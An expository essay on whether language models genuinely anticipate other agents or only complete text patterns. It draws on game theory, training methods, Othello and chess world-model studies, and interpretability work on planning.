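# Do language models that anticipate other agents go beyond next-token pattern recognition?

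## Language models, games and the question at issue

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For several years, economists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied how these models play games, which here means any situation where the best move depends on what somebody else does. The models often play well, and their written explanations tend to mention the opponent, including what it probably believes and how it might react. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this behavior.

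Some researchers think language models are capable of strategy in the full sense. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) asked whether the models are "a new form of strategic intelligence" and reported what they consider compelling evidence that the models are. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) described a later simulation in which models led rival states through a nuclear crisis. Payne credited the models with "rich theory of mind", meaning that they reasoned about an adversary's beliefs and anticipated its actions. Payne's essay on the simulation, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), makes the standard behind this conclusion plain: judging how far to trust an enemy, and what the enemy thinks of you, is "what strategy is all about".

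Others think the models are drawing on text they have learned well. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that, for famous games, a model retrieves and recombines solutions already worked out in textbooks and exam answers rather than computing them from the rules of the game. Ankit Maloo writes in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* that models have "learned the language of strategy more than the dynamics of strategy". On the nuclear crisis, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, so one should expect a model that learned from them to escalate.

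These objections all appeal to pattern completion, the idea that a model produces an output because similar outputs followed similar contexts in its training, without working out what the output will lead to. The sceptics' claims are limited, though. Teo's argument covers games whose solutions are in the training text, and Teo accepts that newer models, which write out steps before answering, do some strategic reasoning within the limits of the computation available to them. Maloo thinks a different kind of training would help. Better models have not ended the argument. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had recent models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game of hidden roles and lies, and was impressed by their bluffing but still found limits in how they plan over a long game.

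### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has a number, and a model's vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Barolo explains that older models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received chunks rather than separate letters.

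Pre-training, the first stage of training, uses a single task, next-token prediction. Developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it web pages, along with books, code and academic papers. The model receives a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, this penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so it is larger when the model considered the correct token less likely. To generate text, the trained model computes the probabilities for the next token, a program draws one token from them and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

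The training text of language models includes plenty of writing about strategy. Game-theory textbooks, for example, state that each player in a certain coin game should show heads with probability one half. A model trained on a few of these textbooks can then give a high probability to the word "half" when the topic comes up again, without calculating anything about the game.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in what is called post-training. They usually begin with more next-token prediction on selected examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the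 score, or reward, can come from human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. At this stage the model no longer has a fixed text to match, and any sequence of tokens can earn the reward, whether or not anyone has written it before.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares two systems on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. The system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. The reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, checked them against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Writing out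 the steps helps because the model computes each token from the text before it, which then includes the intermediate results.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how two models were trained. Both use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and were pre-trained on trillions of tokens. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning on problems in coding, mathematics, science and other fields to teach them to solve problems by chain of thought. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. OpenAI describes the same general approach to training in its 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6.

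Maloo's complaint starts from the fact that coding and mathematics exercises involve no opponent who responds. Human negotiators learn from counterparts who exploit a weak concession, whereas a model, on this account, learns mostly from descriptions of such encounters and from raters who judge a message without seeing how anyone reacted to it. It is hard to tell from outside how far this is true of the newest models, since developers disclose little about how they train them.

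### Games, forecasts and equilibrium

Game theory has precise terms for how a player takes another player into account. A simple example is the game of matching pennies. Two players, Ada and Ben, each put a coin on the table at the same time, heads or tails up. Ada wins a point from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a point from Ada if they differ. These points are the payoffs, the numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each player.

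| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada shows heads** | Ada +1, Ben −1 | Ada −1, Ben +1 |
| **Ada shows tails** | Ada −1, Ben +1 | Ada +1, Ben −1 |

Ada would like to know what Ben is about to do. A forecast is a probability for each action he might take next; suppose she gives heads the probability q and tails 1 − q. Showing heads then earns her q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) points on average, which comes to 2q − 1, and showing tails earns 1 − 2q. If Ben has been favouring heads and she puts q at 0.7, heads is worth 0.4 points to her and tails −0.4. Heads is therefore her best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given the forecast. Making the forecast and responding to it are separate jobs, and a player can manage one and botch the other. (Influencing Ben, by doing something now in order to change what he does later, is a further job again.)

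Ben can make the same calculation. If he expects Ada to show heads, he will show tails. If she anticipates that, she will switch to tails too, which gives him a reason to go back to heads. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium here, because the loser could always have won by showing the other side of their coin. The equilibrium requires a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing at random with set probabilities. When Ben shows heads exactly half the time, both of Ada's options are worth 0 on average, so she has no reason to stop showing heads half the time herself. The same holds for Ben if Ada does the same.

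Choosing heads half the time is safe, since no opponent can beat it on average. But if Ben shows heads 70 per cent of the time, this strategy still earns nothing on average, while a player who had noticed his habit would earn 0.4 points a round. It also requires no forecast of Ben's choices. A language model that plays the equilibrium may have learned the strategy from a book, so equilibrium play alone is poor evidence that the model can anticipate a particular opponent.

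In some games, predicting the other player's move does not change one's own best move. One example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the game Payne and Alloui-Cros used for their tournaments. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. In their version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. When the game is repeated, an opponent can punish a defection in later rounds, so it matters a great deal whether the opponent retaliates or forgives.

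### Level-k reasoning and theory of mind

An equilibrium is what players would reach if they all fully anticipated one another, but most people stop reasoning well before that point. Level-k reasoning is a model of such players, in which a level-0 player does not reason about others and each higher-level player best-responds to the level below.

The standard illustration is a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Level-0 players pick at random, so a crowd of them averages about 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses 33.3. A level-2 player expects 33.3 from everybody else and guesses 22.2, and level 3 guesses 14.8. The level-k guess is (2/3)^k × 50, which shrinks towards 0, the Nash equilibrium. (The formula ignores the small effect that a player's own number has on the average.)

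Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, compared models' guesses with human guesses from an earlier experiment, in which 168 students averaged 34.7 and 130 professionals from economics and psychology conferences averaged 21.7. By the formula, those averages correspond to about 0.9 and 2.1 steps of reasoning, but they do not show how much individual guesses varied: 37.7 per cent of the professionals and 11.9 per cent of the students guessed 0.

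Those people played a two-person version, in which the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 60, the average is 40 and the target is 26.7, which is much nearer to 20. No guess does better than 0, whatever a player expects the other to choose. Trencsenyi and colleagues chose this version partly because the many-player game probably appears in language models' training text. But the two-person game rewards noticing this arithmetic fact more than anticipating the other player.

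With many players, reasoning more deeply can give a worse result. If the crowd guesses 33, the winning number is about 22, and a guess of 0 loses even though it looks more sophisticated. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) turns this into a test for language models. The opponents range from level 0 to level 9, and the correct play against a level-j opponent is that of level j + 1, so no single memorised answer is right against all of them.

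In level-k reasoning, a player models the others as following a procedure with a certain number of reasoning steps. Theory of mind is the broader ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use those inferences. For example, someone uses theory of mind when they expect a friend to look for her keys where she left them, even though a flatmate has since moved them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strategic reasoning in humans is related to this capacity. A player can sometimes do without it, though. Ada can reach her forecast of 0.7 by counting the coins Ben showed in earlier rounds, without thinking about his mind. But that count is a poor guide if Ben has just overheard a false rumour that she always shows heads. No earlier round resembles that situation, so she has to infer what he will do from what he now believes.

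Language models are trained on a great many written examples of people making inferences of this kind. Ackerman (2026) writes in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* that the models may have learned to mimic these examples, and that it is unclear whether they have learned causal models of other minds that they can use in arbitrary settings. Either mimicry or a causal model would produce the right answer on a problem close enough to the training text.

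## What next-token training does and does not imply

Some sceptics argue that language models can only mimic, rather than use a causal model, because they are trained to predict the next token. The strength of this argument depends on what "next-token prediction" means, and people use the phrase in at least four different senses.

It can mean the training task, in which the training program lowers the penalty −log p on each token. This task is less short-sighted than it sounds. The probability a model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

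p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The penalty for each token is −log of the probability the model gave it, so the penalties add up to −log of the probability the model gave the whole passage. If working out where a passage is heading makes the words in between easier to predict, training favours a network that works it out.

The phrase can also mean that the model outputs one token at a time. We can infer very little from this about how the model chooses its output, since a chess program that searches millions of positions could also print its moves one token at a time.

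People also use the phrase for the internal computation, which is what the network does between receiving the text and giving the probabilities. The training task scores only the probabilities, so it doesn't specify how the network computes them. Finally, the phrase can mean that a model's abilities are limited to what its training text contains. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are mechanically next-token predictors but denies that the pre-training task limits what a finished system can do. If a program carries out the model's output as an action and adds the result to the text, the predictor becomes a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far.

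### The sceptical argument

The sceptical argument starts from the training task and ends with a conclusion about reach. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Developers train language models to predict text.
2. Training of this kind yields only statistical regularities of text.
3. Strategy requires more than that, such as a model of what the other player believes and will do.
4. Therefore language models have no strategy.

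The argument that next-token training prevents language models from anticipating other agents combines claims from different writers, and few people defend all of it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known source for the claim about statistical regularities. It argues that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model's training data contains only the form. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to go together. It also denies that the model's text rests on "any model of the reader's state of mind", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. If the paper is right, a language model cannot anticipate other agents.

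Bender and colleagues were writing about models such as BERT and GPT-3. Their evidence came from researchers who removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and found that the models had been relying on them. Bender and colleagues also warned that people interpret language by imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions, even when there is no speaker. I think that warning holds even if the rest of their argument is wrong.

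The same caution applies to a model's written remarks about what its opponent fears or expects, because a fluent remark looks the same whether or not the model made anything like a forecast.

People have since applied the parrot label to models quite unlike the ones in the original paper. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes the strong version of the idea, which is that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, ultimately explain everything a model does.

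Ankit Maloo, among others, claims that strategy requires more than next-token pattern recognition, and he contrasts "word models" with world models. When an investor publishes a thesis, the text leaves out how much money is at stake, how the investor timed the publication and what the investor would do if proved wrong. Maloo calls text "the residue of action", and the skill lies mostly in what nobody wrote down. But he blames the training signal and proposes a different one, so he would not extend his conclusion to every possible language model.

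The opening claim, that developers train models to predict text, is true of pre-training but incomplete for any current model, because reinforcement learning follows. The argument depends mostly on the claim about statistical regularities. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer a similar claim from linguistics, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman". Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple word-sequence statistics cannot capture grammar, and some linguists infer that language models, which also learn from word sequences, cannot capture it either. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this inference confuses the data a system learns from with what the system can represent. People learn to speak from sounds, for example, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds.

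One of Futrell and Mahowald's examples partly supports both positions. Researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design, to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a faulty rule based on word order. Other researchers later trained models on the same data with a different objective, and those models learned the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure. So a network can learn hidden structure from strings of words, but it can also fail to. Futrell and Mahowald accept that each case has to be examined separately.

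### A hidden board and a planned rhyme

The best-known case is Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on lists of Othello moves. Each token stood for one of 60 squares. They did not give the network the rules or the layout of the board.

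After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time in games outside its training data, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

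They then looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white, and at the best layer it got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong in a network with random weights.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe read one disc as having a different colour. They then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas its original predictions would have had 2.68 errors on that board. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which is hard to explain by similar games in the training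 data.

Later work strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white, and that simple vector arithmetic can edit these representations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

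These experiments refute the general claim that next-token training can yield only surface statistics, but they don't show that it yields strategy. The players in the 20 million games moved at random, so the network learned which moves were legal, and training did not favor good moves. The board is also easy to recover because the list of moves determines it completely. An opponent's intentions are harder to recover because many intentions can lead to the same moves. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) cites a general result that hidden variables cannot be recovered without extra assumptions from data that depends on them nonlinearly. Separate experiments are therefore needed to test whether probes can find beliefs about an opponent.

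Writing a rhyming couplet comes closer to strategy, since a poet has to choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using a replacement for parts of the model built from units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

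When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. In the carrot poem, the edit worked only at the line break. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

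Other researchers have since looked for planning in models that anyone can download, and they disagree about how common it is. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Being able to read the future word from the model's activations is not enough, since one could do the same with a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6. One of their tests was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model needs to have settled on "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". Among the five sizes of Qwen-3 whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. In couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

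Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1 billion parameters upwards. When they altered a model's activations at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, the middle of the second line often changed along with its ending. Steered towards words like "light", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Hanna and Ameisen also tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of model cannot fully explain why the two teams disagree. They may disagree partly because Maar and colleagues looked for a plan to use some word from a family of rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for a plan to use a specific word. The same model may also plan on some occasions and not on others. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B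 switched between planning and improvising within a single programming task.

So models trained to predict one token at a time sometimes choose words for what they will lead to, which pattern completion, as defined earlier, does not involve. But in these experiments the models plan only for their own future text, and no other agent interferes while they write a couplet.

### Accurate prediction without the underlying structure

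A model can also predict very well without accurately representing what produces the data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Although the paper proves that a model has recovered the rules completely if it is always right about which tokens can come next, a model that is nearly always right may have recovered none of them.

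Vafa and colleagues described a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and may choose any column that is not full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. Legal next moves are therefore weak evidence of a world model. They proposed checking longer continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, and should distinguish sequences that lead to different states.

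They applied this to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of intersections 97 per cent of the time. But it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, and the street map the researchers reconstructed from a model's directions contained impossible streets. They then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the percentage of journeys that remained valid.

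| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The model trained on random wandering performed far better, presumably because its training data included so many unusual routes. The same was true in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed most of the new tests and kept making legal moves after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed almost at once.

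This matters for strategy because most writing about strategy describes people making sensible moves. A model trained on that writing could do well until an opponent makes an unexpected move, just as the shortest-route model did well until it faced a detour.

The tests have weaknesses. They count a token as allowed if the model gives it more than a chosen probability, so the results can depend on that threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes avoiding the threshold by searching for sequences that make the model fail. The general-purpose language models in the 2024 study are also old. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the answer, but when two sets of statements left the same seatings open, it often gave inconsistent verdicts on further clues.

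A second study suggests that a model may predict accurately without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted the model's answers were nonsense, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

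In the same study, models trained on Othello and then asked for the whole board often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to do their original task. By the same reasoning, a model trained on records of negotiations might represent only as much about the negotiators as helps it predict the transcript, which could be a great deal or very little.

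### Chess without search

Chess is a harder case for both sides. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest transformer scores each legal move in the current position and plays the one with the highest score. Unlike Stockfish, it does not explicitly search through possible replies.

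The chess model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in its training data, so it had not memorised the answers. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained on ordinary text, solved 66.5 per cent.

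A sceptic can fairly call this pattern recognition. Stockfish did the searching beforehand, and the transformer learned to approximate the results. Its weaknesses fit that description too. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves or in five, but both options had the top score, so nothing favoured the faster one. It also had no record of which plan it had been following, so it could switch between winning plans and sometimes draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to select the move in such positions.

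However, a network can look ahead internally even when the program around it does no search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, another leading program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, and interfering with information about future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though it varied a lot with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences can also override the look-ahead. Leela's network learned by playing against itself, so these results may not carry over to the transformer trained on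 Stockfish's estimates.

How chess bears on the sceptical argument depends on what strategy means. If it means choosing well against an opponent who is trying to win, pattern recognition was enough in this case. If it means holding to a plan, the transformer fell short. If it means anticipating a particular person, chess is a poor test, because both players see the whole board and a strong move does not depend on knowing who the opponent is. Maloo makes this point by contrasting chess with poker, where players hide their cards and a good bet depends on what the others believe.

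### Training on outcomes

Next-token training makes a model more likely to produce what people wrote in a given context. Reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes can also favour early tokens whose benefit comes only much later.

Next-token training and training on reward can lead to different play in matching pennies. Suppose a model plays as Ada, who wins a point when the two coins match and loses one when they differ, and has learned from records of equilibrium play to show heads half the time. More next-token training on those records will keep it there, because half is the frequency in the data. Suppose the model is then rewarded with its winnings against Ben, who shows heads with probability q. If the model shows heads with probability h, its average payoff is (2h − 1)(2q − 1). When q is 0.7, this is 0.4 × (2h − 1), which rises with h, so training pushes the model towards showing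 heads every time and winning an average of 0.4 points a round.

But this model may have learned only a new habit. Against someone who shows heads 30 per cent of the time, it would lose an average of 0.4 points a round. Training rewards forecasting only if the opponents vary and the model receives evidence about which kind it faces, such as their earlier moves. Rewarding outcomes therefore removes the incentive to imitate, but what the model learns instead depends on the opponents it trains against.

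That is close to the training Maloo asks for, in which models act among other agents who probe and adapt, and the score depends on whether the model achieved its goal or was exploited. He also notes that this is difficult in practice because nobody knows whether an email was a good move until the negotiation is over. Mathematics and programming are easier because a program can check the answer immediately. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning models learn to reason by imitating successful reasoners and then refining the process, and that people should stop thinking of these models as mere stochastic parrots, even if the models don't fully understand the concepts involved.

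Later mathematical results are evidence that these systems can produce something new. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs line by line, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a startup's research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, the same month.

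Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have been repeating them from their training data. This refutes the claim that such systems only repeat what they have read, but it isn't evidence of how they reason about other agents, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every line and does not adapt to the prover's intentions. Maloo, who doubts that language models can handle a shrewd opponent, had already listed theorem-proving among the "chess-shaped" problems he expected them to succeed at.

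## Predicting another agent, responding to it and influencing it

An opponent, unlike a proof checker, can react to what a player does. "Anticipation" can mean predicting what the other agent will do, choosing a good reply to that prediction, or acting now to change what the other agent does later. Anyone who claims that language models anticipate other agents should say which of these they mean.

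### Forecasts, best responses and influence

Let h be the history, everything a player has observed so far. Let a be an action open to the player and b an action open to the other agent. A forecast, q(b | h), assigns a probability to every b given h. Observers can score a forecast without knowing how the player used it. In the coin game matching pennies, Ada wins if her coin matches Ben's. A forecast that Ben will show heads with probability 0.7 is good if he shows heads about 70 times in the next 100 rounds, even if Ada ignores it and shows tails every time.

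In this notation, the best response, which maximises expected payoff, is

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_b q(b | h) × u(a, b)

Here u(a, b) is the player's payoff when the two actions are a and b, the sum runs over every action b the other agent might take, and argmax picks the a that makes the sum largest. The forecast stays fixed while the player compares different values of a. This is correct within a single round of matching pennies, since Ben cannot see Ada's coin before he puts down his own.

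Over several rounds it can go wrong, because Ada's action in one round is part of the history that Ben reacts to in the next. A player who takes this into account chooses a plan π, which is a rule giving an action for every possible history, and judges it by the total payoff over all T rounds:

π* = argmax_π E[u(a₁, b₁) + u(a₂, b₂) + … + u(a_T, b_T)]

E is the expected value. Each bₜ follows the probabilities q(b | hₜ), and the history hₜ includes the player's own earlier actions. A player exercises influence when it chooses an action partly for its effect on the other agent's later actions. This requires a more extensive forecast than best-responding, because the player has to know what the other agent would do after histories that have not happened and may never happen.

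In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between predicting a partner's behaviour ("literal" theory of mind) and adapting to it ("functional" theory of mind).

### Ten rounds against tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a simple strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. As before, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

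Suppose Ada knows that she is playing ten rounds against tit-for-tat, so she can predict its every move with certainty. If she chooses her best response one round at a time, she always defects, because defecting scores more within any single round. She scores 5 in the first round. Tit-for-tat then defects in the remaining nine, and she scores 1 in each, for a total of 14.

Now suppose she also counts the effect of her own moves. Defecting against a cooperator gains her 2 points immediately. But tit-for-tat will defect in the next round, which lowers her score in that round by 3 points if she cooperates and by 4 if she defects. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only in round ten, when there is no next round. She cooperates nine times, defects once and earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, and no other plan does better.

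| How Ada plays | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 9 | Round 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, one round at a time | 5 | 1 each | 1 | 14 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 each | 3 | 30 |
| Counts the effect of her moves | 3 | 3 each | 5 | 32 |

Ada forecasts perfectly in both the 14-point game and the 32-point game, so a test of her forecasts alone would give the same result for both. Her record from the 14-point game is also misleading. Her opponent defected in nine rounds out of ten, which looks like hostility, but all nine defections were replies to her own. If she used this record to estimate how often her opponent cooperates, she would get 10 per cent, and she would have no data on what happens after she cooperates.

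### Frequencies and effects

Counting how often one event follows another gives a conditional frequency. A player who wants to influence someone needs to know the effect of an action, which can differ greatly from that frequency.

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, the party making demands is strong in 50 and weak in 50, and its rivals can see which. Strong parties threaten more often, and their threats work better.

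| Party | Disputes | Threats | Rivals yielded after a threat | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Weak | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 38 | 76% |

Someone who records only threats and their outcomes will find that the rival yields after 76 per cent of threats. A forecaster who knows only that a threat has occurred can use this figure, because four threats in five come from strong parties. But a weak party deciding whether to make a threat should expect it to work only 20 per cent of the time, because making a threat does not make the party strong and its rival can see that it is weak.

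Statisticians use different notation for the two. P(yield | threat) is how often rivals yielded to the threats that parties chose to make, here 0.76. P(yield | do(threat)) is the probability that a rival yields if a party makes a threat, whether or not that party would normally have made one. If all 100 parties threatened, and rivals treated the extra threats like the ones in the table, the second probability would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

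Even the 20 per cent may exaggerate what a weak party's threat achieves, since some rivals might have yielded anyway. Suppose that, among parties that made no threat, rivals yielded to 8 of the 40 weak ones and 9 of the 10 strong ones. Rivals would then have yielded to 20 per cent of weak parties and 90 per cent of strong ones whether or not they made a threat, so the threats would have accomplished nothing. Yet across both groups combined, rivals would still have yielded in 76 per cent of disputes with a threat and only 34 per cent of those without.

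A language model trained on written accounts of such disputes is in the same position as the person keeping the record. If the accounts mention who was strong, next-token training can teach the model the 20 per cent figure as easily as the 76 per cent one, and a weak party could safely use its answer. The answer may be unsafe if the accounts leave out something the rivals could see, and Maloo complained that text leaves out a great deal of this kind. By contrast, reinforcement learning can train a model on the results of its own threats. If it plays the weak party, most of those threats will fail, and it can learn this even if it never learns why.

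### Strategic moves

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) defines a strategic move, such as a threat or promise, as one that influences another person's choice in the mover's favour by changing what that person expects the mover to do. This is narrower than influence as defined above. Cooperating with tit-for-tat influences its next move, but isn't a strategic move in Schelling's sense, because tit-for-tat only copies the other player's last move and has no expectations to change.

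In some of Schelling's examples, players gain by making their own options worse. An army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may withdraw. A severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim, because the blackmailer expects the victim to refuse.

Schelling also works out how large a threat should be. Say that Ben can comply with a demand of Ada's or refuse. If he complies, she gets 1 and he gets 0. If he refuses, she can let the matter drop, which gives her 0 and him 1, or punish him, which costs her Y and him X. Without a threat he refuses, since he knows that she would then rather let it drop. But suppose she can commit herself to punishing a refusal with probability r. Refusing is now worth (1 − r) − rX to him, and complying is worth 0, so he complies if

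r > 1 / (1 + X)

If Ben would lose 4 by being punished, any r above 0.2 is enough. Schelling then adds a chance m that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size, perhaps because Ada has misjudged what Ben wants. Her expected payoff is (1 − m) − m × r × Y. If m is 0.2 and Y is 10, a threat to punish for certain gives her −1.2, which is worse than making no threat, while a threat to punish with probability 0.25 gives her 0.3. A driver with an armed hitchhiker in the car can make this kind of threat by speeding up, since a small risk of a crash may make the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window.

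The right value of r depends on X, Ben's cost, and Ada finds it by solving his decision problem as part of solving her own. She cannot get it from a table of how often threats succeed. If she learns that Ben minds punishment less than she thought, she can recalculate r without having seen a similar case before.

### Planning with theory of mind

Psychologists have mostly tested theory of mind by asking people to predict what someone will do. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) argues that people also use it to change what others do, think and feel, and that influencing people this way is harder than predicting them and has different requirements.

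In their running example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north, either by working out what he believes or by having noticed that he goes to the last place he saw the truck. Both methods give the right answer, so a correct prediction does not show which one she used.

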